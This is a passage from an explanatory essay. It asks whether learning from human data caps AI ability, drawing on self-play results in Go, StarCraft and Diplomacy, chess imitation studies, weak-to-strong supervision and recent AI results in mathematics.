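A model can also write its own problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write and solve short programming puzzles. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out whichever one is missing. Running the program in Python checks that the puzzle works and that the solution is correct, so nobody needs to write an answer key.

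The model gets a separate reward for setting puzzles, equal to one minus the share of attempts that solve the puzzle, except that a puzzle no attempt solves earns nothing. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the reward is 0.875. If seven do, it is 0.125, and if all eight do, it is zero. The model therefore learns to set puzzles that are hard but still possible for it, which lets it avoid the zero-advantage groups without a teacher.

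After practising only on programming puzzles, a general 7-billion-parameter model improved its average mathematics score by 10.9 points, and a version pretrained more heavily on code improved by 15.2. Across mathematics and programming together, models trained this way scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. This weakens the idea that people must keep supplying the practice problems, at least in programming.

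The title refers to data used after pretraining, since every model in the study had already learned from a large amount of human text. The gains also grew with the size of the starting model. Among the models specialised in code, the gain was 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion, and 13.2 with 14 billion. The smaller models fell further behind, when they should have caught up if reward could make up for a weak start. Because the scores are averages, they could rise just because training drew out abilities the models already had, so they don't show whether the models learned to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

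The 7-billion-parameter code model began 3.6 points behind the general model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. A base model's score before reinforcement learning is therefore an imperfect predictor of its score afterward. The code model apparently had knowledge that its first mathematics scores did not reflect, and it learned to use that knowledge by training on its own puzzles.

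## Games learned from human records and from self-play

Games come closer than any other field to a controlled comparison between human data and experience, because the rules are exact, every game has a result, and researchers have trained very similar systems with and without human records in several games. Most of these results date from 2015 to 2022. The results in Go support Sutton's view, while those in StarCraft and Diplomacy mostly count against it.

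### Go with and without human games

DeepMind first trained the *policy network* of its Go program, AlphaGo, to imitate human experts by predicting their moves, then improved it with reinforcement learning. A second network, the *value network*, learned to predict the winner from games the policy network played against itself. During a game, a search program used the policy network to choose which moves to explore and the value network to judge the resulting positions. One version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A stronger one, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

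*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It starts with random weights and learns by *self-play*, playing against copies of itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 30%, but the search tries it in 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations because it leads to good positions. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move from 30% towards 75%. This uses the same loss as behaviour cloning, but the moves the network copies come from the program's own search. Training also teaches the network to predict who won. The improved network guides a stronger search, which produces better moves to learn from.

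After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. This result is weak evidence about the value of human data because the two programs also had different network designs. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on the same self-play games, two design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Together, these changes would account for most of the 1,446 points that separated AlphaGo Lee from the final version of Zero.

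For a fairer test, DeepMind trained a second network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero on human games from an online Go server, most of them played by amateurs. In games between professionals, this network predicted 54.3% of the moves, while AlphaGo Zero predicted 49.0%. The human-trained network also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training and finished much stronger. As in the chess position where an imitator reproduced human blunders, predicting human moves more accurately did not lead to stronger play.

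Zero predicted the winners of the professional games better than the twin did, although it had not trained on any human games. Its average squared error was 0.177, the twin's was 0.207, and always guessing even odds would give 0.25. One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the data table is clear. The twin had also trained on the results of human games, but with a hundredth of the weight on that part of its training, so its error is weak evidence of what a system could learn from a record of results alone. The experiment also didn't compare the twin with the amateurs whose games it copied, so it doesn't show whether an imitator can beat the players it imitates.

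AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, is a better test of the starting-point claim because it used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating human games.

| Program | Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Began with imitation | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Began with imitation | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Began with imitation | 4,858 |
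| AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days | None | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero, playing without search | None | 3,055 |

Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master also used hand-designed features and quick simulated playouts, so the match can't isolate the harm done by the human games. It does show that Zero lost nothing in the end by doing without human games. The last row matters for other fields because search depends on knowing the rules exactly. Without search, Zero dropped by more than 2,000 points and was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan.

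During its training, Zero rediscovered much of what people had worked out over thousands of years, including standard corner sequences, and went on to favour variations that professionals had not known. Beginners learn early about "ladders", simple capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but Zero learned them only late in training. The 2017 paper already contained a cautious version of the ceiling claim, that expert data "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner". According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote in a comment published alongside the paper that reinforcement learning systems could do much better than those relying on human expertise.

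DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to other board games with AlphaZero. Chess programs were already superhuman, but their builders had tuned them closely to chess. Sutton, who plays chess, told Patel he was impressed by how patiently AlphaZero gave up pieces for a long-term positional advantage. He attributed its improvement over AlphaGo to learning from experience without human knowledge, though the tests of network design suggest that this was only part of the reason.

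MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, was a general method, but it had to train a separate system for each game, an observation Patel passed on from the philosopher Toby Ord. Sutton answered that nobody had tried to build one agent for all the games, and that a person meets chess and video games as different situations in a single world. He may be right in principle, but the board-game results are still evidence about how to reach great skill in one narrow activity at a time.

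### Why StarCraft was harder to explore

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of what the other is doing. A match lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, with about 10^26 possible choices at each step. DeepMind's AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

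AlphaStar used human data in three ways. It first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it was then penalized whenever its choices diverged from those of the imitation-trained model. In some games, it also earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which a player had built the first twenty buildings and units. The researchers added these uses of human data one at a time in a simplified test with one map and one match-up.

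| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |
| Built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |

The version with no human data scored far below the game's very easy opponent, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores zero. DeepMind (2019) put the game's elite opponent at around the "gold" level of human players, a middling rank.

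Vinyals and colleagues explain the failure with the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training pushes it back towards ground units. To discover that aircraft are worth having, it would have to build them and use them skilfully in the same game, through a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. If a plan needed even twenty particular decisions, each with a 10% chance of being made, the agent would carry out the whole plan on average once in 10^20 games, far more than the 29 million games in AlphaGo Zero's longest training run.

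In self-play, one copy usually wins, so there is something to reinforce, unlike when a language model fails every attempt and receives no useful reward. But the wins come from strategies the agent already uses. Search helped Zero get past this limitation by looking ahead with the exact rules. AlphaStar learned without search because it couldn't see everything its opponent was doing and had too many possible actions to search.

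Starting from imitation of human play accounted for most of the benefit of human data, raising the rating from 149 to 1,020. Imitation alone had already reached 936, so reinforcement learning added just 84 points when nothing kept the agent near human play. Keeping it near human play and rewarding human strategies added another 520. Human data therefore gave the agent a competent start, then kept it using a wide range of sensible strategies while reinforcement learning selected the best.

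This doesn't fit Sutton's statement that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice. He could reply that the ablation runs, which stopped after 10 billion steps, were too short for learning from scratch. That is possible, and the researchers call only *naive* exploration intractable. OpenAI Five, which beat professionals at the video game Dota 2, learned without copying human games, but according to the paper by Vinyals and colleagues it relied on hand-designed rewards. Such rewards can mark the steps toward a win, so human knowledge still guided its exploration.

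### Self-play in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy separates the difficulty of exploring from the difficulty of playing with people. Seven players compete for 34 "supply centres" on a map of Europe. They write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and a player who never cooperates rarely gets far. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

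In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA without human games. They began with a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. A player often has more than 10^20 possible actions in a turn, so random exploration has little chance of finding a good one. In one example, only two of Austria's actions prevent France from gaining a strong position, and random sampling finds each about once in a million tries.

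DORA handles this by starting from actions its network already rates highly. It picks a place on the map, randomly changes the orders of the units next to it, and keeps the new action if it does better against the opponent's current strategy. In a test of training methods, this raised the agent's rating from 927 to 1,023, whereas trying completely random orders raised it only to 956. A huge number of possible actions therefore doesn't make human games necessary. The designers did supply one piece of knowledge, that the effects of neighbouring units' orders tend to depend on each other.

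After an adjustment for luck, DORA scored 78% over 26 games against top human players in the two-player version of Diplomacy, even though they could practise against it as much as they liked.

#### Safe strategies and shared conventions

In theory, self-play should work in this kind of game, a *two-player zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every such game with finitely many moves has a *minimax* strategy, which gives the best result a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, this strategy is to choose among the three options at random with equal probability. Even an opponent who knows this strategy cannot beat it on average.

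Self-play can approach a strategy that is safe against every opponent, because a copy of the agent will exploit any weakness and training will then correct it. The process can cycle, with rock giving way to paper, paper to scissors and scissors back to rock. Algorithms avoid this by averaging over past strategies or by training against old versions of the agent, as AlphaStar did. The agent never needs to see how people play, because such a strategy is also safe against them.

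In practice, agents only approximate this. DORA was better than the top humans it played, but when Bakhtin and colleagues trained new agents specifically to beat a fixed copy of it, the best of them won about 86% of games against DORA's strongest configuration.

Games that reward cooperation are different because self-play can settle on a convention that people don't use. Everyone driving on the left is an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can do better by switching sides alone, and so is everyone driving on the right. Cars trained by self-play from scratch would settle on one side or the other, but they couldn't learn from their own games which side people use. A car that had learned to drive on the left would do well among its copies but would be dangerous in Paris, where people drive on the right.

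Diplomacy has many such choices. Two players may both benefit from attacking a third, but they have to agree on where to attack, which unit moves and which supports it. A support order that doesn't match the move is useless. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA on the full seven-player game, where an equal share of the score is 14.3%. A single DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, scored 11.0%, while a single SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. Two versions of DORA trained from different random starts had apparently learned different conventions for these choices, since one copy of either among six of the other scored only 3% to 8%.

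Having more than two players isn't enough to cause this problem, because self-play has produced superhuman play in six-player poker, where players have little need to cooperate. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that where cooperation matters, self-play can fail to produce good partners for people even with infinite computing and memory. For example, they write, agents that invented their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English.

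#### An agent tied to human play

Their agent, Diplodocus, takes the conventions from human games and uses reinforcement learning to improve on the play. It chooses its policy π to maximise

*u*(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where *u* is the expected score, τ is a model that imitates human players, KL measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the price of departing. In the simplest case, the probability of a move is proportional to τ × e^(*Q*/λ), where *Q* is the move's expected score.

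For example, people might play move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, although B is worth 0.05 more. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives B a probability of about 15%, close to the human rate. With λ at 0.01, the probability rises to 94%. A move that people almost never make would remain rare at either setting, even if its estimated value were the same as B's.

Diplodocus models the other players as having a mixture of λ values, from low (nearly pure reward-seeking) to high (close imitation of human play). It chooses its own moves with a very low λ, except on the first turn. It therefore predicts that other players will behave roughly like people but doesn't copy human mistakes.

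In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game had one AI agent and six humans, who didn't know which player was the agent. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the score and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13%, about an average player's share, and ranked 32nd. It had done much better in the two-player game, where it beat top players. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans.

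As with AlphaStar, agents did better against a mixed group of bots when training kept them close to human play. DORA, which began from nothing, scored 13%. An agent that began with networks trained on human games and then learned by unrestricted self-play scored 15%. A version that limited its drift from human play scored 20%, and Diplodocus, which stayed tied to the human model throughout training, scored 28% to 29%. Starting from human data helped little when self-play could then replace the conventions learned from it. Staying close to human play also didn't limit Diplodocus to the level of the people it had learned from, since it finished above nearly all the humans in the tournament.

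### When a system can do without human data

AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulator and a clear reward, because the rules of Go determine the result of every move and who wins, and it could play millions of games in days. These conditions were not sufficient in other games. StarCraft also had an exact simulator, a definite winner and up to 16,000 simultaneous matches for each agent, but the agent trained without human data still lost to opponents designed for beginners. Seven-player Diplomacy had the same advantages, but DORA's self-play led to conventions that other players didn't share. Learning from scratch also requires that an agent can reach good play through steps it is likely to try, and that success doesn't depend on fitting in with people's habits.

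Mathematics written in a formal language is most similar to Go, although AlphaProof still depended on people to supply its problems. Programming has some of the same advantages, but tests check only what someone thought to specify.

Most other tasks have no perfect simulator, so an agent has to wait for real results or rely on a model that may be wrong. A company that tried one new pricing policy a week would take more than 90,000 years to run as many trials as Zero did in three days. That comparison overstates the difficulty, because Zero learned very little from each game by human standards. People become strong at Go after thousands of games, and an agent that learned as efficiently could manage with far fewer trials than Zero. Until such an agent exists, learning from human records is the easiest way to avoid most of the bad attempts.

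The need to fit in with people is even more common outside games. Doctors, teachers, managers and drivers all follow conventions that could have been different. An agent could in principle learn these from experience, by dealing with people and seeing how they respond, and Sutton would count that as reinforcement learning. But it couldn't learn them through self-play, and its early mistakes would affect real people. Recorded human behaviour lets it learn most of the conventions before it deals with anyone.

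## Imitators that outperform the people they learned from

Diplodocus finished above nearly all the humans in its tournament, but it used reinforcement learning and search as well as human games. A system that only imitates can sometimes outperform the people it learned from too, because it learns from many of them. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) suggests that an imitator could average out people's mistakes, answer each question like the people who know most about it, and connect pieces of knowledge spread across different people. Cunningham found little clear evidence of superhuman imitation at the time, but researchers have since tested all three ideas.

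### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose five chess players each choose between a good move and a blunder, and each picks the good move 60% of the time. If they choose independently and then vote, the majority is right 68% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five of them pick the good move, which are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%. With 101 such players, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

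If each player finds the good move only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right just 32% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2%. Voting exaggerates whatever the group tends to do. A greedy imitator, like the one in the first chess example, in effect holds this vote among the people in its training data, so it does better than a typical one of them where most are right and worse where most make the same mistake.

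When a question has many possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if far fewer than half of the people give it. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no language model could have read about them before. They simulated experts who wrote short paragraphs about these facts, each believing the true version of only 20% of them and a randomly chosen false version of the rest. After training on paragraphs from 100 such experts, GPT-2 completed more than 80% of the facts correctly if it always gave its most probable answer. This worked because about twenty experts believed the true version of a typical fact, while the other eighty were spread over many different false versions.

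Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the idea on chess games between people. They trained three language models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from the free site Lichess. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. They gave the models each game as text, without the board or the rules. The researchers rated each model from 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three strengths. A model lost the game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries.

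The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, although one passage gives a figure nearer 1450 for the weaker one. A player with a 500-point rating advantage can expect to score about 95%. The models reached these ratings only when the researchers set the temperature to 0.001, so that they nearly always played their most probable move.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove why the temperature matters in the simplest case, where every expert is equally likely to have supplied any given move. A perfect imitator that samples from its probabilities then acts like a randomly chosen expert at each move, so it earns the group's average reward, which can't exceed the best expert's. If it always chooses the most probable move instead, it in effect takes a vote among the experts.

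The vote helped most in a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The lower temperature improved the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder.

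The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform the players it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who often slips, but a 1500-rated player doesn't play like a 2000-rated player who slips. They found some support for this in positions common enough to compare, where players' choices became less varied as the rating limit rose. They also caution that a model's success at removing human errors isn't evidence that it can find solutions beyond human experts.

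### Copying weak players and strong ones

Maia, an earlier chess program, shows the same pattern over a wider range of skill. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine networks, each trained to predict the moves of Lichess players at one rating level between 1100 and 1900. They write that each network plays better than the people it copies, because playing Maia 1100 is like facing "a committee of 1100-rated players" whose individual mistakes tend to cancel.

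The ratings that the Maia chess programs earned in play suggest that only the weakest version outperformed the people it learned from. Maia 1100 was rated 1459 on Lichess in blitz, a fast form of chess, which is about 300 points above the middle of the rating band it was trained on. At about the same time, Maia 1900 was rated 1644 on Lichess, about 300 points below the middle of its band. These figures are rough because people choose whether to play a bot, and regular opponents can learn its habits.

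Voting also leaves some mistakes uncorrected. In one position that Anderson and colleagues describe, a tempting pawn move is wrong, but the Maia models predict that people stop playing it only when they are rated around 1500, so a committee of weaker players would choose it. Even when a person makes a serious blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. Other mistakes are closer to random, and *Maia-2* (2024) reports that worse moves are generally harder to predict.

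Copying strong players produces weaker play, probably because strong players calculate several moves ahead, whereas Maia chooses a move without searching. Maia can learn which moves good calculation usually leads to, but it will sometimes miss the detail that makes a move fail.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) provide evidence for this explanation in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. They trained a network called Allie on 91 million Lichess games by players of all levels. The record of each game began with the two players' ratings, so the researchers could later ask Allie to play at a chosen level. This puts into practice Sutskever's suggestion to ask a model what a more capable person would do, except that the training data includes players at the requested level.

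Allie was asked to play at 2500, a rating above 99.6% of Lichess players. When it always chose its most probable move, it performed at 2260 against opponents rated about 2500, and it lost 75% of its games against players above 2400. When it instead picked moves at random, weighted by its probabilities for players at its opponent's level, it performed at 2136. Asking for expert play and choosing the most probable move therefore helped, but left the model well short of the experts.

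The researchers then let Allie search ahead. It had also learned from the recorded results to predict who would win, and it used those predictions to compare possible continuations. It examined about 50 per move on average, and more where it predicted that a person would think for longer. With search, its performance rating was 2528. Allie had learned only from human games, so the human data contained enough information for play at this level, but a system that only copied moves couldn't make full use of it.

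| System | People it copied | Rating in play | Difference from its sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Transcendence* model | Up to 1000 | 1450–1500 | About +450 to +500 |
| *Transcendence* model | Up to 1300 | About 1500 | About +200 |
| *Transcendence* model | Up to 1500 | No higher than its sources | No gain |
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | 1459 | About +300 |
| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | 1644 | About −300 |
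| Allie, most probable move | All levels, asked for 2500 | 2260 | About −240 |
| Allie, with search | All levels, asked to match opponents near 2500 | 2528 | About level |

These ratings aren't strictly comparable because they depend on the opponents. The version of Allie that performed at 2260 against 2500-rated players performed at only 1799 against 1100-rated players. The *Transcendence* models played only the chess program Stockfish, so their margin over the humans they learned from could be larger or smaller than their results in 300 games show.

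### Learning from the people who know

Outside chess, people don't all write about the same things. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 30% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes four-fifths of the text about law and the cryptographer writes four-fifths of the text about cryptography, a model that copies them in those proportions will be right 78% of the time on each subject, and so on the whole test. It outscores both people without taking a vote, because it has learned who usually writes about each subject.

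If both people write equally about both subjects, the model scores 60% and gains nothing. If each writes mostly about the other's field, it scores 42%. Abreu and colleagues prove the general condition for two experts: each must be more likely to write about the questions they answer better than the other does. In their simulation, where each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model came close to a perfect score when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

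The condition often fails in real life. Cunningham's example is astrology, where the people who write most may know least about whether the predictions come true. He expects a similar problem with conspiracy theories and some political subjects. Asking the model for an expert's answer may help if the text shows who the experts are and the model has learned to tell expertise from confidence.

### Connecting facts from different people

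An imitator might also answer a question that none of its sources could. Suppose one person writes that an inventor was born in a certain village, and another writes that the village is in a certain county. A model that has learned both facts could work out which county the inventor was born in, even though nobody has written it down.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. They trained it on the simulated experts' paragraphs and on 80,000 two-step facts that a single expert could work out, then asked it questions that required knowledge from two experts. The model had learned nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the answer that most often appears with part of the question, would have scored 20%.

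When the model wrote out the intermediate step, the village in the inventor example, its score rose above 60%. Writing this step splits a question that no single expert could answer into two that different experts could. A modern model that reasons at length can do this many times, so the mechanism matters more than you would guess from the modest scores.

No individual knew this kind of answer, but it follows from what people had already written. Abreu and colleagues say their account doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. It therefore weakens any claim that imitation can't go beyond what individuals know, but it doesn't show that imitation can find answers that depend on a new experiment, such as the effects of an untried drug.

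### Strong models with weak teachers

An imitator can also beat its teacher because it already knew more than the teacher did. OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to learn whether people could one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. A small model stood in for the people.

As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the method, the researchers first fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct answers, which makes it the weak teacher. They then fine-tune a large pretrained model on the teacher's answers, mistakes included. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers to measure how well it could have done. The share of the gap recovered is

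(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is a score on the same test. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied every mistake would recover none of it.

The recovered share depends strongly on how far apart the teacher and student are in ability. On OpenAI's image-recognition test, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the student recovered a large share when the teacher scored close to the student's ceiling of 0.74, and that the share fell steadily as the teacher got weaker. This is discouraging for Burns and colleagues, who are concerned with the gap between people and systems far more capable than people.

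Burns and colleagues also tried adding a term to the training loss that makes the student more confident in its own predictions, so that it can disagree with the teacher. This improved results on most of their 22 language tasks. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why disagreement can help. Under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. According to the same analysis, a student trained for too long eventually fits the teacher's errors.

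These experiments mostly elicited ability the student already had from pretraining, and the weak answers mainly showed it which task to do. They still matter for Silver and Sutton's objection to human raters, because a model doesn't have to fall to the level of the labels it trains on. But they don't show where ability beyond the human record would come from.

### Mistakes that build up

An imitator's errors can compound, which matters more in long tasks. A system that learns to drive from a careful driver's recordings may never see how to recover when the car is halfway off the road, because the driver never let that happen. One small steering error can take the system into a situation the recordings don't cover, where it's more likely to make another. LeCun's worry that a language model drifts away from human text is a version of this problem.

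Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how badly an imitator's mistakes can compound. Suppose an imitator has a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps, as long as it stays on the expert's path. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong. The usual bound multiplies the error rate by the square of the number of steps, which gives 0.01 × 100² = 100 mistakes. If the imitator could learn to recover, the bound would be roughly the error rate times the number of steps, or one mistake.

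The first figure is deliberately pessimistic because it treats every slip as if it ruined all 100 steps, including the ones before it. Even if every step after the first mistake were wrong, the expected number of mistakes in this example would be about 37. Chess imitators also do better than the worst case, partly because human players often get into bad positions and the game records include the moves they play next. Although Allie had learned only from real games, its preferred move was legal in 99.9% of positions from games of random moves, and in 96.6% of those where the king was under attack.

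*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), by Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell, proposed DAgger, a method for teaching an imitator to recover from its mistakes. The imitator acts for itself, and an expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached. The developers add these corrections to the training data, train again and repeat. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.* It combines experience with human data, because the learner's own actions create the situations but the expert still supplies the correct actions. It can therefore correct the drift, but it does not remove any limit set by the expert's judgment.

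*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), a more recent theory paper by Dylan Foster and colleagues, suggests that plain imitation isn't as far behind as the 100-to-1 comparison implies. Part of the difference comes from how one measures the harm from a mistake. If all that matters is whether the car arrives, a slip can cause at most one failed journey, however many steps remain.

The training loss also limits how much an imitator's results can differ from the expert's. If its total loss over a complete demonstration is only 0.02 nats above the lowest possible, a standard inequality guarantees that the chance of any outcome, such as arriving safely, differs from the expert's by at most 10 percentage points. This holds for a journey of 100 steps or 10,000, although keeping the total loss that low over 10,000 steps requires much more accurate predictions at each one. Such guarantees concern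 how closely an imitator matches the expert, so they give no reason to expect it to do better.

### How far above the sources

Cunningham distinguishes four standards for judging whether a system answers questions better than people. Its error can be smaller than that of the average person, the average of everyone's answers, the best single person, or whichever person is best on each question. He thinks imitation can easily meet the first three by reducing noise and combining expertise. The last is much harder, because the system has to beat the lawyer on law and the cryptographer on cryptography.

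The *Transcendence* models trained on weaker players appear to meet the third standard, since they outperformed every player whose games they saw, but the researchers had removed all the stronger players from the data. The average rating on Lichess was 1525 (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*), so the largest of these gains took a model from the level of weak players to roughly that of an average one. The clearest case of the fourth standard is the model that combined facts from two experts, but both the experts and the facts were invented.

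## Whether language models level off near expert ability

In chess, copying people's moves made a model stronger than weak players but left it weaker than strong ones. If language models learn in the same way, the ceiling claim predicts that they will improve fast at first and then slow down. While a model is worse than the people who wrote its training text, it can learn from nearly every page. As it approaches the level of the best experts, it can learn from fewer pages, and once it passes them, from none. People who reject the claim see human skill as one level among many and expect a model to keep improving at about the same rate as it passes that level.

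Test scores can also level off while models keep improving. Suppose each new model has four times the odds of solving a test problem as the previous one. If the first model solves half the problems, the next three solve 80%, 94% and 98.5%. The gains shrink from 30 points to 14 to 4, although the models are improving at the same rate, because scores can't exceed 100%. To reveal a ceiling at expert level, a test must allow scores higher than experts get. The result also depends on whether the model is compared with an average person, the best expert, or everyone who has ever worked on the problem.

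### Mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with answers a program can check. At launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. Epoch AI later found errors in many FrontierMath problems and in June 2026 published a corrected set of 43, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this set and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

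The two scores come from different versions of the test, but corrections between versions can't account for most of a rise that large. The human baseline is each problem's author, who knew the answer, so Astra hadn't gone beyond what people already knew. It had probably passed any individual expert, though, because no single mathematician could probably have solved the whole set.

Open problems have no recorded human solution for a model to imitate. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They were written by the unreleased model behind the company's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, the language AlphaProof used, so a program has checked every step of those proofs. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, so not all 722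 are confirmed discoveries. Open problems are also an uneven measure of expert ability, since some remain open only because few people have tried to solve them.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states where a certain function equals zero and describes how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines.

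The next day, the Mathlib Initiative, which uses Lean to formalise mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They ran these on an inert export of the library, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

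Lean can verify that a proof establishes the theorem stated in a file, but not that this theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* raised this difficulty before the certification and predicted that the review would take weeks. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

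The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge says his method also proves a generalised version, which the joint statement does not certify. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

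Computer checks have therefore confirmed that the proof is correct, but they can't show how much of it Claude found. Alpöge says he built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One technique in that proof doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He works for the company that makes Claude, and he announced the proof the week the company went public. But even if Claude supplied only the technical steps, nobody had carried them out before.

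None of this looks like levelling off near the ability of the best experts. It doesn't undermine Silver and Sutton's argument, though, because a proof checker supplies the kind of reward they recommend.

### Work that no program can mark

If human data sets a ceiling on language models' ability, the ceiling should be clearest on tasks where no program can grade the output and training depends on human writing and ratings.

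Persuasion doesn't fit this prediction. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

But persuasion is an unusual case. Silver and Sutton's objection that human raters may reject the better medical treatment has little relevance here, because listeners can hardly be wrong about whether they are convinced, even when they are wrong about the facts. Training a model to write answers that people prefer is therefore close to training it to persuade, and the gap between human judgment and actual results that creates the ceiling in medicine barely exists.

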